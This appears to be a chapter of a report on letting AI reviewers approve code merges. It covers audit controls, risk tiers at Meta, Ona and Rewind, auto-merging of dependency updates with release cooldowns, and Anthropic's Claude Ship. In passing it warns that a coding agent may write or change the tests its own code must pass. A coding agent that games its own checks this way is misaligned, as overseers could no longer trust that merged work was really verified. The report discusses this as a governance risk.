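Under the written control, "high-risk changes still require a human reviewer who is not the PR author." For other changes, "every AI-approved merge gets retroactively reviewed by a human on a weekly basis." The table shows how the policy works for each kind of change.

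| Situation | What must happen | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The change touches any path on the high-risk list | A person other than the author approves before merging | The person's review and a "human-review" label |
| The change touches no such path | A person or the AI reviewer approves before merging | A formal review; if the AI gave it, an "ai-approved" label |
| The AI's recommendation is anything but a clear approval | The bot requests changes | The bot's formal review |
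| An AI-approved change has merged | A person checks it in the weekly review | The labels and the list of merged changes |

The high-risk list includes infrastructure, login tokens, database migrations, customer encryption and outside packages. A pull request that changes any listed file is high-risk. The list and the script that applies it are themselves high-risk, so an engineer can't get an AI to approve a looser definition of risk. If a later edit makes a low-risk pull request high-risk, the workflow removes the earlier "ai-approved" label.

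Mirage uses Claude Opus as the reviewer. Claude leaves comments and a recommendation, and a separate step turns the recommendation into a formal GitHub review from a dedicated bot account. Mirage considers this step important for SOC 2 because a comment isn't a recorded approval. Every Friday, a script collects the merged pull requests for the retrospective, and Mirage uses any gaps the reviewer finds to improve the automation.

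In accounting terms, the AI's approval is a preventive control, which acts before damage occurs, and the Friday review is a detective control, which finds damage afterwards. A malicious engineer who gets a harmful change outside the listed paths past the AI could have it running for up to a week before another person is due to look. This arrangement would not meet SLSA Level 4, which requires two people to agree to a change before it enters the branch. Under AS 2201, an auditor could rely on the Friday review to make up for a weak approval only after finding that the review is precise enough to catch a material error.

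The retrospective also has to remain a real review. Checking 300 merges at two minutes each takes ten hours, so a reviewer is likely to skim, as ordinary approvers do. A company that copies the policy should bar authors from checking their own changes on Friday, cap how many changes each person checks, and record what the checks find. Even after the company and its auditor agree on a control, a later audit still has to test whether it worked.

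### Whether an approval means that someone understood

The blog TianPan.co argues that an approval has compliance value because it establishes a chain of human accountability, in which someone understood the change and can answer for it, not because a second person looked at the code. In its example, a developer asks an AI for an interface that handles health records, and the AI writes 300 lines and the tests for them. The developer finds the code plausible and runs the tests, and a colleague approves the change. The log shows that two engineers reviewed it, but neither reasoned through the access rules or checked what the tests cover.

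The argument has little support in the text of the rules. TianPan.co says SOC 2 requires "authorized personnel" to review and approve all code changes, but neither of the two criteria it cites contains that wording. None of the five regimes makes approvers certify that they understood every line. Many auditors may still read the rules as the blog does. The argument has more support in the rules on competence. PCI DSS requires manual reviewers to know secure coding and states that the process should be "effective at discovering security vulnerabilities". Under AS 2201, a control is deficient if the person performing it lacks the competence to do so. An engineer who approves code that she can't follow arguably fails both standards.

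This objection applies to human approval as much as to AI approval. Yu and colleagues found that experienced reviewers approve more and comment less, which suggests that many recorded human approvals reflect little understanding of the change. If auditors need the approver to understand each change, keeping a person's name on it doesn't ensure that.

TianPan.co recommends recording what people actually assessed, such as whether the change stayed within the expected components, how it connects to existing systems, and whether it follows the required access patterns. A company could let an AI look for defects and ask a person to sign off only on those points. The auditor would then have a narrower but more accurate claim than "reviewed and approved".

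### What auditors have said

Auditors' published advice sets a lower bar than TianPan.co does. Sathyanarayanan (2023), then a senior manager at the accounting firm BDO, wrote *A Candid Look at the Shifting Landscape of Change Management for Audit* for the journal of ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors. He keeps the traditional separation of duties for any change that reaches production, and his minimum is that "more than one person should be aware of the changes". He was discussing automated deployment, not AI approval. Mirage's low-risk changes might meet his minimum, since a second person learns of each one by Friday, but he doesn't say whether that person may learn of it after release.

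His advice on evidence applies to AI approval. Auditors mostly use change tickets to check approvals, he explains, but a list of tickets may miss changes made without one, so auditors should find the source that lists every change to production. He also warns against approvals in chat, because some companies delete messages after 60 to 90 days. A reviewer requirement is ineffective if any engineer can set the number of reviewers to zero, so auditors should examine who can edit the repository's rules.

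EY's *AI vulnerability discovery is reshaping SOC reporting* recommends that companies tie their code analysis to specific controls and account for the findings, their response to each one, and how long repairs took. EY also argues that companies cannot justify treating suppliers of build and deployment tools as low-risk vendors. An AI reviewer whose approval can merge code is one of those tools, so the company should assess its supplier as well as its output.

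The blog TianPan.co reports that the AICPA acknowledged in 2025 that its working groups were still exploring how to update the criteria for AI-assisted development. It also reports that COSO, whose internal-control framework underlies much of SOC 2, published guidance on generative AI in February 2026 that covers AI-driven change management. According to the blog, companies must document when AI models change and check that their controls still work. These are a blogger's summaries, so a company should read the AICPA and COSO documents before it bases a control on them.

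Practitioners are still asking one another what auditors will accept. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, RK, a user of the compliance automation service Vanta, asked whether anyone had passed a SOC 2 audit with no human approver for some tiers of changes. RK also asked how others define "approval" in the control, what evidence their auditors required, and how to stop Vanta's pull-request test from flagging every automated merge as a failure. Before merging its first AI-approved change, a company should ask its own auditor whether its proposed definition of "approval" is acceptable and what evidence the audit will require.

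## Sorting changes into risk tiers

A risk tier is a class of changes that share one approval rule. Mirage's policy uses a list of file paths to sort changes into two tiers. Predicting, before a change merges, which tier it belongs in is harder than writing the rules. In *MR Risk Assessment for Duo Code Review*, a plan to give every merge request a risk level, GitLab acknowledges that nobody reliably knows today which ones are risky. GitLab therefore intends to show reviewers the level and the reasons for it first, and to decide later whether the level should affect who reviews.

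### What makes a change risky

A change is risky if it is likely to fail or if a failure would do a lot of damage. Engineers call the extent of the possible damage the blast radius. A team can judge both by looking at six things:

- The files it touches. Some have caused incidents before, and some belong to services that everything else needs.
- Data and permissions. A mistake in login code, or in the code that keeps customers' data apart, can expose information that nobody can make private again.
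- Reversibility. A team can switch off a bad feature in minutes, but it can't restore backups that a new retention rule has deleted.
- Dependants. A fault in shared code reaches every program that uses it.
- Test coverage. Passing the tests means little if they don't exercise the changed code.
- The author. Someone new to a file is more likely to misunderstand it.

Meta has tested some risk signals against its own history. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of the company's Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a diff (Meta's word for a pull request) is to cause a serious incident. From almost 100 possible signals, the engineers kept about a dozen, including earlier incidents in the same file or folder, whether the file belongs to a critical service, how complex the changed files are, and how many diffs the author had already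 merged. Test coverage and reversibility are not on the list, so a team that cares about them needs another way to check them.

Coding agents complicate the last criterion. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that reviews and merges low-risk diffs without human involvement. RADAR evaluates an automated author by its track record. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Suh and colleagues), a study at Amazon's Prime Video, excludes information about the author from its risk assessment, partly because scoring individual developers raises privacy concerns.

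The number of changed lines is a poor measure of risk, though teams often use it. In *Review is the bottleneck now*, North (2026) describes the policy at Rewind, a data backup company. He compares a 12-line database migration, which can lock a table of 50 million rows and take the product down, with 3,000 lines of regenerated code that carry almost no risk. Kurup and colleagues scored methods of finding risky changes by F1, which combines the share of risky changes found with the share of warnings that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. A model that used only the size of the change scored 0.565, while one that used only the structure and complexity of the code scored 0.809. Size is still useful as an upper limit. Rewind's AI doesn't review changes above about 10,000 lines, because North thinks no reviewer can usefully hold that much in mind.

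### Who sets the tiers

Ona, which sells coding-agent software, doesn't let engineers classify their own changes, because the choice would tempt them to understate the risk. Engineers should still be able to raise the tier of their own changes, and at Rewind anyone can require a human reviewer with one command.

The criteria need to come from people who know what has gone wrong before. Rewind had an AI scan each of its repositories for sensitive paths, such as those that handle credentials or separate customers' data. People then reviewed the proposals for each repository, discarded some and added what the AI had missed. North advises against a shared template, since an edit that is safe in generated code may be dangerous in a service that stores passwords.

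Each organization within Meta sets its own risk thresholds. That suits a company with very different products, but the teams with the longest review queues also have the most reason to loosen the rules. Adams and colleagues report that one organization relaxed the threshold for automated authors so far that the risk score no longer filters their diffs, leaving the filtering to AI review. Security and on-call engineers deal with the failures, so a company should give them a say before a team loosens its threshold.

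### Path rules, AI readers and risk scores

The simplest classifier is a short program that looks at which files changed. It gives the same answer every time, and an auditor can read it. Cloudflare uses such a rule, reproduced by sysdesign-wiki, to decide how many AI reviewers check a change, but not who approves it. A change gets the full set of reviewers if it touches more than 50 files or any security-sensitive file. Otherwise, a change of up to 10 lines in at most 20 files is trivial, one of up to 100 lines gets a lighter review, and anything larger gets the full set.

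Rules based on file paths let through dangerous edits to unlisted files and hold up harmless edits to listed ones. Meta once used paths chosen by experts to decide which diffs to block during holiday periods. According to Abreu and colleagues, the lists reflected individual impressions of risk, took constant work to maintain and treated every file on a path alike. The lists blocked even diffs that only added a comment.

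An AI model that reads the change can recognize a comment and notice when a harmless-looking line turns off a permission check, but it may be bad at predicting incidents. Kurup and colleagues gave Claude models the diff, its description and some business context for 2,980 Prime Video changes, 149 of which had caused an incident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with six labeled examples did best. It caught 78% of the risky changes, but only 16% of its warnings were correct. At those rates it would send about a quarter of all changes to a person. Newer models may do better. A tier policy also mostly needs answers to narrow questions, such as whether a change affects who can log in, and these are easier than predicting an outage.

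A learned risk score comes from a model trained on past changes and their outcomes. Kurup and colleagues' best model caught 79% of the risky changes, about the same share as Claude, but 93% of its warnings were correct, so it would send only about 4% of changes to a person. The data set was small and the test mixed older and newer changes, so the results don't show how well the score would predict future incidents.

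Abreu and colleagues tested their risk-scoring models on Meta diffs that were later than the ones used for training. Blocking the riskiest 10% of diffs caught 42% of the incidents with their best model, and blocking the riskiest half caught 88.5%, which left about 35 of the 305 incidents in the half rated less risky. Training used more than 850,000 diffs, 1,981 of which had caused an incident. A company with 20 recorded incidents can't train a score like this, and even a good score is based on little evidence about a new service that hasn't failed yet.

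These methods fail in different ways, so combining them makes sense. At Rewind, AI reviewers report what they find, and an ordinary program turns the findings into a risk grade. The program also enforces a list of paths that always need a person, whatever the AI found.

### Why an unsure classifier should send the change to a person

Kurup and colleagues treat a change as risky once the model's estimated probability of risk reaches just 20%, because missing a dangerous change is worse than reviewing a safe one. Suppose an incident takes 40 hours of work, a review takes half an hour, and a reviewer catches half of the faults. Review then saves more time than it takes whenever the chance of an incident is above 2.5%. So a change that a classifier rates 90% likely to be safe should still go to a person.

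The calculation depends a lot on how well people review. If they skim and catch one fault in ten, the break-even chance rises to 12.5%. Yu and colleagues found evidence that attention fades, so this is a realistic worry. A classifier that is unsure about half of all changes will tire reviewers. The team should then improve the classifier or the tests, or merge less, rather than lower the standard for "sure", which would hide the problem.

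### RADAR at Meta

Adams and colleagues write that Meta built RADAR because code review was falling behind. Over a year, diffs per developer rose by 51%, with AI agents responsible for over 80% of the growth, and the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell. RADAR handles diffs from automated sources in four steps, and a diff that fails any of the first three goes to a person.

1. The diff has to be eligible. RADAR excludes open-source code and code subject to Sarbanes-Oxley. Much of the automated work comes from runbooks, which are prepared prompts for one type of change. A runbook must have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and have a low revert rate, meaning that few of its merged changes were later undone. Daily caps limit how many diffs a runbook can merge.
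2. The Diff Risk Score has to be low enough. Runbooks with strong records use a threshold called P50, under which the safest 50% of diffs qualify. Others use P20, which admits only the safest 20%.
3. A language model reads the code. It must place every edit in a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding comments, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A single risk signal, such as a logic error or security hole, disqualifies the diff.
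4. The diff merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

Some automated changes skip the risk score and the AI review. Meta has programs that each make one fully specified edit throughout the codebase, and engineers vet each program once instead of checking every diff.

Human-authored diffs have a much stricter default threshold, P5, and the author must have an eligible role and belong to an on-call rotation. A diff that passes can merge immediately and get its human review afterwards. If it also meets stricter criteria, RADAR waives that later review. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that "human-authored" diffs may contain AI-assisted code. A company that copies this design should decide which route applies when an engineer submits an agent's work under her own name.

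RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and merged 331,720 of them, with a peak of about 25,000 reviews a day. The diffs it reviewed had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the production incident rate of other diffs. These figures show that Meta can merge hundreds of thousands of changes this way without an obvious disaster, but not that RADAR reviews better than people do.

RADAR picks the safest changes, and the comparison group contains all the risky ones. This could matter a lot, because with Abreu and colleagues' best model, the safer half of diffs had about an eighth as many incidents as the riskier half, before any AI review. RADAR's other filters would widen that gap. The rates also cover all the diffs that RADAR reviewed, about 200,000 more than it merged, and a diff that never merges can't cause an incident. Only a randomized comparison with human review would isolate the effect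 of RADAR's review.

The paper also reports that safety did not decline when Meta relaxed a threshold from P25 to P50, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible diffs. But it gives totals for the whole period, not separate incident rates before and after the change, and other parts of the system may have changed at the same time. The paper's claim that RADAR cut the median time to close a diff by "over 330%" can't be right, because a time can't fall by more than 100%. It presumably means that human-reviewed diffs took several times as long. The reported 35% reduction in time spent in review is easier to interpret.

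Meta uses the same score to add review for its riskiest diffs. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a randomized trial on more than 15,000 diffs from the riskiest 5%. In the treatment group, the system assigned an extra reviewer with relevant experience and warned authors who tried to merge without approval from that person or another recommended reviewer. Authors could override the warning by giving a reason, or clear it by adding a plan for safe rollback. The share of diffs whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, and review time rose by 0.45%. The trial is good evidence that extra attention changes what people merge, though a lower score doesn't prove fewer incidents.

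### Ona's six criteria

A smaller company can start with a simpler policy. Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, explains how Ona spent two weeks noting which pull requests got nothing from the human reviewer except an approval, and then wrote criteria to match. An AI agent reviews every pull request and can approve one only if it meets all six:

- It changes fewer than 1,000 lines.
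- It doesn't touch protobuf files, which define the format of data that programs exchange.
- It contains no database migrations.
- It doesn't alter infrastructure or the configuration of automated checks.
- It doesn't alter the logic that decides who can log in or what they may do.
- It doesn't alter audit logs or monitoring.

If a pull request fails any criterion, or the agent notices something else worth checking, a person reviews it. A person also clicks the merge button on every pull request, and Ona treats that click as the approval event for SOC 2.

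Ona's head of product design and engineering must approve any change to the criteria, the classification program or the agent's prompt. Replacing the AI model also counts as a material change to the policy. This is sensible because only some of the criteria are mechanical. A program can count lines, but the agent has to judge whether an edit alters login logic, and a different prompt or model could judge the same edit differently, letting different changes through under the same written policy. A team that buys its AI reviewer should find out whether the supplier can replace the model without notice. Before accepting a new prompt or model, the team can run the old and new versions on past pull requests and have a person read every one that moved to a lower tier.

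Stark reports that in the four weeks after the switch, the median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes, and merged pull requests rose from 1,316 to 4,149, with 39 contributors before and 43 after. Ona changed how it assigned reviewers at the same time. Stark also notes that engineers began writing smaller pull requests to stay within the criteria, so part of the increase in merged pull requests probably reflects the same work split into smaller pieces. He reports no figures for defects or reverts, which the policy could have increased or reduced.

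### Two changes that looked routine

Athena Intelligence, whose output of code changes rose about 32-fold after it adopted agents, also sorts changes by how much damage they could do. Senior engineers review changes to the database schema and a few sensitive features. "Mechanical" refactors, meant to reorganize code without changing what it does, get a quick pass with automated checks. The company's engineering lead writes in *What code review becomes* (2026) that "a 'mechanical' change that wasn't" caused its first production incident of the agent era.

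The company doesn't say what broke, but the label was a weak point. "Mechanical" describes what the author meant to do, so an agent that accidentally changed the program's behavior may still use the word. In Meta's vetted programs, someone can check the label because engineers have approved the exact edit in advance. Athena now requires every agent to begin its pull request by stating what behavior changed and what can't have changed, and the reviewer verifies that claim. This should help more if the reviewer runs tests against the claim than if the reviewer only reads it.

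Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a second case, in which an engineer submitted a one-line change to a production service, the kind of edit that normally gets a quick approval. Anthropic's AI reviewer flagged the change as critical because it would have broken the service's authentication. The engineer fixed it before merging and said they wouldn't have caught the problem alone. A rule based on size would have put this change in the lowest tier, and so would a rule based on file paths if the file wasn't on its list.

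Anthropic picked this example for a product announcement, but it also reports that its reviewer found something in 31% of pull requests under 50 lines, compared with 84% of those over 1,000 lines. Small changes have fewer problems on average, though still too many to ignore. The example also weakens the advice to send doubtful changes to a person, because a person would probably have approved this one. An AI reader should therefore check every change, including those that a person must approve.

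### Five pull requests under one policy

Suppose a company that sells subscriptions writes this policy:

- Tier 1 covers user documentation and stylesheets. An AI reviewer may approve the change if the required checks pass and the reviewer is sure that the change affects only wording or appearance.
- Tier 2 covers everything that no other tier mentions. An engineer who neither wrote the change nor prompted the agent must approve it.
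- Tier 3 covers login, permissions, payments, customer data, database structure, deployment settings and this policy. The engineer responsible for the affected system must approve, and the pull request must explain how to undo the change.

A list of file paths sets the lowest tier a change can have. An AI reader then checks what the change does and can raise the tier but never lower it. If the AI is unsure about a Tier 1 change, the change moves to Tier 2. The process runs again after every edit.

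| Pull request | Tier from the path list | What the AI reader reports | Final tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling in a user guide | 1 | Only wording changed | 1 |
| Restyles a page and hides one panel on phones | 1 | Unsure whether users need the panel | 2 |
| Cuts a timeout from 30 seconds to 3 in a shared configuration file | 2 | The login service uses this setting | 3 |
| Adds an index to a database table with 50 million rows | 3 | No fault found | 3 |
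| Renames a variable in the login code | 3 | No change in behavior | 3 |

The documentation change merges without human approval. The path list should name the user guide's folder rather than every text file, because some repositories also keep instructions for coding agents in text files, and editing those can change how agents behave.

The AI reader is unsure about the styling change, so an engineer opens the page on a phone and finds that the hidden panel contains the button for canceling a subscription. No test covered this, and the check takes a minute.

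The configuration change is the most dangerous of the five to classify by path alone. Meta (2025) reports that configuration changes are a large source of its incidents, second to code changes. This one changes a single number in a file that many services share, and the path list alone would let any engineer approve it. The AI reader traces the setting to the login service, so the change reaches the engineer responsible for login, who knows that some customers' sign-ins take five seconds. If the AI reader had missed the connection, the change would have stayed in Tier 2, where the approver might well have missed it too.

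The migration stays in Tier 3 even though the AI reader found nothing wrong. Building the index could lock the table while customers are using it, and removing the index afterwards wouldn't undo the outage. The database engineer asks for a method that doesn't lock the table.

The renamed variable didn't need expert review, but it gets it anyway because the AI reader can't lower a tier. If such cases become common, the company could add a narrow exception for edits that an ordinary program can prove harmless, such as changes to comments alone. An AI reader's assurance that nothing changed wouldn't be enough, since Athena's incident began with a change that somebody thought was mechanical.

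## Automatic merging of dependency updates

A dependency is outside software that a program relies on, such as a library for handling dates. For years, bots have opened pull requests that update projects to newer versions of their dependencies, and some teams merge these automatically, without a person reading them. Mirage is more cautious and puts outside packages on its high-risk list. Automatic merging of dependency updates is the closest precedent for merging agent-written changes without human approval, but the reasons teams gave for it were weaker than they looked.

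### What the bots change

A project lists its dependencies in a file, often alongside a lock file that records the exact version of every package it installs. When a newer version appears, a bot edits these files and opens a pull request. The best-known bots are GitHub's Dependabot and Renovate, from the software company Mend. Dependabot opens version updates to keep a project current and security updates to replace versions with known vulnerabilities.

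*Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He et al., 2022) studied 1,823 GitHub projects and found that Dependabot had opened a median of 204 pull requests per project. With auto-merge, the platform merges a pull request as soon as it meets the branch's requirements, so nobody has to merge it by hand.

GitHub's documentation provides short scripts for automatically approving and merging Dependabot updates. One checks that Dependabot opened the pull request and then approves it. Another turns on auto-merge only for small fixes to one named package. The pull request then waits for whatever approvals and checks the branch requires. A failing test won't stop the merge unless the team has made its tests required checks, so GitHub advises teams to require them.

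Renovate has built-in auto-merge. According to its documentation, the bot merges only after checks pass, unless the team configures it to ignore tests. It can also push an update straight to the shared branch without opening a pull request, leaving only a commit as a record. If a repository requires a review, an administrator can exempt Renovate from the rule or install a helper app that approves every pull request Renovate wants to auto-merge. The helper app doesn't assess the update, so auditors should know that its approval only satisfies the platform's required number of approvals.

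### Which updates teams merge unread

Many packages follow semantic versioning, a convention in which a version number has three parts. A patch release (4.2.1 to 4.2.2) fixes bugs, a minor release (4.2 to 4.3) adds features without breaking existing uses, and a major release (4 to 5) may break them. Renovate's maintainers say refreshing the lock file is probably the lowest-risk update to auto-merge. They also suggest auto-merging updates to style checkers and other development tools, and patch and minor releases of packages that have reached version 1.0. They generally advise automating any update that a team would merge anyway.

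Some teams go further. The script in Nais' *Dependabot with auto-merge*, a guide for users of the Nais application platform, merges every Dependabot update except major versions. For the scripts that a project uses in GitHub Actions, it merges major versions too. This is lenient, because these scripts often run with credentials that can change the repository. Danjou, who runs the merge automation company Mergify, is a little stricter in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*. He would auto-merge an update if it passes the tests and a dependency scan and has a clean changelog.

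*ADR-011 Patching Expectations* (2024), a proposed policy from the UK's Office of the Public Guardian, advises against auto-merge because nobody would be responsible for a given merge, and the bot might merge at night or on a bank holiday. A team can easily fix the timing by limiting merges to working hours. It can also name an owner for automatic merges, but that person would be responsible for updates they didn't choose to accept.

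*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that use Dependabot. Its figures imply that about 14% of them turned on GitHub's built-in auto-merge for at least one Dependabot pull request between July 2025 and April 2026. The share using any form of auto-merge is higher, because this count leaves out merges by outside tools and custom scripts.

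Teams that merge these updates unread assume that the change is narrow and predictable, that it comes from a known source, and that the tests will stop a bad one. But a two-line diff can bring in thousands of lines that nobody on the team has read. A minor or patch version number is only the publisher's promise of compatibility, and Tanaka and colleagues cite studies that found breaking changes in such releases of Java packages.

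Trusting known publishers is also a weak safeguard. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) tested a rule that accepts a release only from an account that has published the package before. The rule would have accepted all 21 malicious releases on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, for which researchers could identify the publisher, because in each case the attacker had used a past publisher's account.

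### Whether tests catch a bad update

In the survey by He and colleagues, about 85% of developers agreed that they merge a Dependabot pull request quickly if the tests pass. One developer wrote that 99.99% of these pull requests merged automatically.

In *Can We Trust Tests To Automate Dependency Updates?*, Hejderup and Gousios (2021) measured how much protection tests give in 521 Java projects that showed signs of good testing. In the median project, the tests exercised 58% of the calls to direct dependencies, the packages a project itself chose. Coverage fell to about 20% after including transitive dependencies, the packages that those packages need.

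The researchers then made more than a million artificial updates, each containing one simple fault, such as a reversed comparison. On average, a project's tests caught 47% of the faults in direct dependencies and 35% of those in transitive ones. The researchers placed the faults in functions that the tests ran, so the tests would probably catch a smaller share of faults elsewhere.

They also examined 22 real Dependabot pull requests by hand and judged four to be unsafe. Three of the four passed the tests, and two of those three were minor releases, which a typical auto-merge rule would accept. But the maintainers confirmed the problem in only one of the three, an update that changed how a text library calculated the similarity of two strings.

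Hejderup and Gousios built a tool that traces whether changed library code can affect the project. It flagged all four unsafe updates, but also 7 of the 15 safe ones. A team that auto-merged only unflagged updates would send nearly half of its safe ones to a person, losing much of the time that auto-merge saves. The study is five years old and covers only Java, and teams can now have agents write tests for the calls that matter most. Still, Danjou remarks that a team afraid to auto-merge trivial changes has a testing problem, and this probably applies to most teams when the change is a dependency update.

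Automatic merging can still be reasonable when a project's tests are weak, if bad updates are rare. Dependabot's compatibility score was meant to estimate the risk of a bad update by showing the share of other projects' test runs that passed with the same update. A study by He et al. found a score on only 3.4% of pull requests, so developers could seldom use it.

Newer studies show how often people accept these updates:

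| Projects | Source of the pull request | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,823 GitHub projects, to early 2022 | Dependabot version updates | 70% |
| nf-core, scientific workflows, 2026 | Renovate | 98% |
| nf-core | Dependabot | 72% |
| nf-core | People | 97% |
| Galaxy, scientific workflows, 2026 | Dependabot | 69% |
| Galaxy | People | 89% |

The nf-core figures come from *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) and the Galaxy figures from *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026). Dependabot's lower merge rates may partly reflect obsolete updates rather than rejected ones. Of the ten closed pull requests that He and colleagues checked, Dependabot itself had closed nine because a newer version or a manual update had replaced them. Merge rates also don't show whether an update later broke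 anything, which is what a team deciding on auto-merge most needs to know.

Slow updating also carries risk. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) followed security fixes for Java packages and found that projects adopted bot-opened updates in 9 days and developer-opened ones in 89. Bots may get the easier updates, but the gap is large enough that a team shouldn't make every update wait for careful review.

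### Waiting before taking a new release

In September 2025, an attacker took over one npm maintainer's account and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and other packages that together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, the community caught the malicious versions in about two hours. In March 2026, malicious versions of axios, another widely used package, also came from a compromised account.

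An update bot that takes every release immediately is vulnerable to such attacks. A later approval may not help, because the checks on a new pull request install the new version, so harmful code can run in the build system before any reviewer sees the change. The defense is to make the bot wait before it opens the pull request, a period called a cooldown or minimum release age.

Tanaka and colleagues trace the idea of a cooldown, which delays an update until the release reaches a minimum age, to a Renovate setting from 2019. npm lets publishers withdraw a release within 72 hours, and a withdrawal could break the builds of projects that had already adopted the release. GitHub added an optional cooldown to Dependabot in July 2025. GitHub's *Dependabot supports configuration of a minimum package age* (2025) recommended it for stable projects, packages with frequent releases, and teams that wanted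 fewer interruptions.

Tanaka and colleagues found that 135 of the 1,462 repositories they sampled had adopted a cooldown by the end of April 2026, most often of seven days. Adoption rose most in March and April, though they can't tell how much of that was a reaction to axios. Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases with a stated reason. Many of these teams were responding to a warning from a security scanner, so the tools' settings matter a great deal.

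Since July 2026, Dependabot has by default waited until a release is at least three days old before proposing a version update, though teams can choose another period or opt out (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). It still proposes security updates immediately.

The best evidence for waiting comes from *A Difference Without a Distinction*, which reconstructed 41 malicious releases. They stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait 40. The longest known lifetime was 2.5 days, so GitHub's three-day cooldown would have outlasted every release with a known lifetime. However, the sample can include only discovered attacks. GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against a dormant backdoor, a maintainer who sabotages the package, or a compromised build system.

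A cooldown also depends on other people finding the attack. Willison, who in September 2026 called cooldowns probably the best defense for now, described them as a hope that someone else will spot the problem. If everyone waits three days, fewer projects will install a bad release and discover the problem during that time. GitHub expects package maintainers, security researchers and automated scanners to find it, and they can examine a release without using it in a product. Detection seems plausible for popular packages but much less certain for obscure ones.

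The details of the setting matter as well. Renovate's *Minimum Release Age* warns of several gaps:

- Renovate's wait covers the packages it updates itself, but the package manager may bring in a brand-new transitive dependency alongside them. Teams should set the same wait in the package manager.
- The release date has to come from the registry, because a publisher could backdate one.
- Security updates skip the wait. A team that auto-merges updates could ask a person to look at a security fix released only hours earlier.
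- Renovate can't enforce the wait itself when it refreshes a lock file, because the package manager chooses the versions. For npm, Renovate passes on a cutoff date. With other package managers, the update that Renovate's maintainers call the lowest risk could bring in the newest code.

### What carries over to agent-written changes

The scope limits used for dependency updates carry over only partly to agent-written code. A program can confirm that a Dependabot pull request changes only version numbers, and a team can similarly confine an agent to one folder or one type of edit, as Meta does with its runbooks. But an agent confined to a source folder can still write almost anything there, whereas a version file allows very few kinds of edit.

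Any exemption should depend on the content of the change and not only on the account that opened it. *Update from Hell* (2026), which tests coding agents on difficult updates, collects bot pull requests that people had to finish by changing source code or tests, work that coding agents can now do. Once an agent has added its own code to a Dependabot pull request, the change needs the same approval as any other agent-written change, but GitHub's sample scripts check only who opened the pull request. An agent may also add a package to the dependency list that the project has never used. This means deciding to trust a new publisher, so a rule for updates shouldn't cover it.

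A cooldown before merging a dependency update helps only if someone examines the release in the meantime. Researchers and scanners around the world can do this because the release is public. Nobody outside the company is examining its agent's pull request, so holding it in a queue for three days would reveal nothing. A staged release, which gives the merged change to a small group of users first, has a similar benefit, though rare faults may still escape because a small group uses less of the software.

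A team can undo most dependency updates by restoring the old version number, and it can revert a small, self-contained agent-written change almost as easily. Reverting the agent's change becomes harder once other changes build on it, which may happen within hours on a team that merges quickly. A team that relies on rollback should therefore keep automatically merged changes small and exclude any that alter stored data. Neither kind of rollback can recover credentials that malicious code has already stolen.

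### What doesn't carry over

A week-old release of a popular package has usually run in many other projects, where some developers would have reported a serious fault. This partly makes up for weaknesses in a team's own tests. An agent-written change has no such history because the company's own systems are the first to run it, so tests that are good enough for dependency updates may be too weak for agent-written changes.

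Tests are also a less independent check on agent-written code than on dependency updates. A dependency bot doesn't normally edit tests, so its updates have to pass ones that people or agents wrote earlier for other reasons, whereas a coding agent may write or change the tests that its own code has to pass. A team can restore some independence by refusing to auto-merge any agent-written change that edits or removes an existing test.

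The content of agent-written changes is also open-ended. When a dependency update arrives, someone has already decided to use the package, and a patch release rarely reopens that decision. With an agent-written change, someone may still need to decide whether it should be made at all.

Agent-written changes are easier to check than dependency updates in one respect. The diff for a dependency update shows the new version number but omits most of the new code, whereas an agent-written pull request shows every line the agent changed. A person or an AI reviewer can read all of it before the merge, although an AI reviewer that approves changes needs its own limits.

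## How an AI reviewer approves a change

Anthropic's Claude Ship divides AI approval among three agents. Code Review looks for faults in a pull request, PR Steward fixes them, and Claude Approvals applies the team's written policy to decide who still has to approve the change. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026), a pull request can be merged without human involvement if the policy permits it and the team has turned on GitHub's auto-merge.

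### What starts a review and what the reviewer reads

A developer can start the process by typing `/ship` in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. According to *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026), a post on Anthropic's developer blog, Claude commits the developer's pending changes, opens a pull request in her name, reviews the code and fixes the findings it judges valid. It then watches the pull request for up to seven days and deals with failing checks, merge conflicts and comments. Administrators can also turn on Code Review and PR Steward for a whole repository, so the agents start without a command. Help Net Security reports that administrators choose how deep the reviews go, how often they run and how much they may cost each month.

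`/ship` opens the pull request as the developer, so GitHub lists her as the author even if an agent wrote the code. This matters later, when people are counted under the policy.

Besides the code, the reviewer reads instructions that the team keeps in the repository. `CLAUDE.md` describes the project, and in `REVIEW.md` code owners can explain what matters most in their part of the code. Osmani warns that the review a developer runs on her own machine reads `CLAUDE.md` but not `REVIEW.md`. A clean local review therefore doesn't show that a change follows rules written only in `REVIEW.md`.

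### How the reviewer checks its own findings

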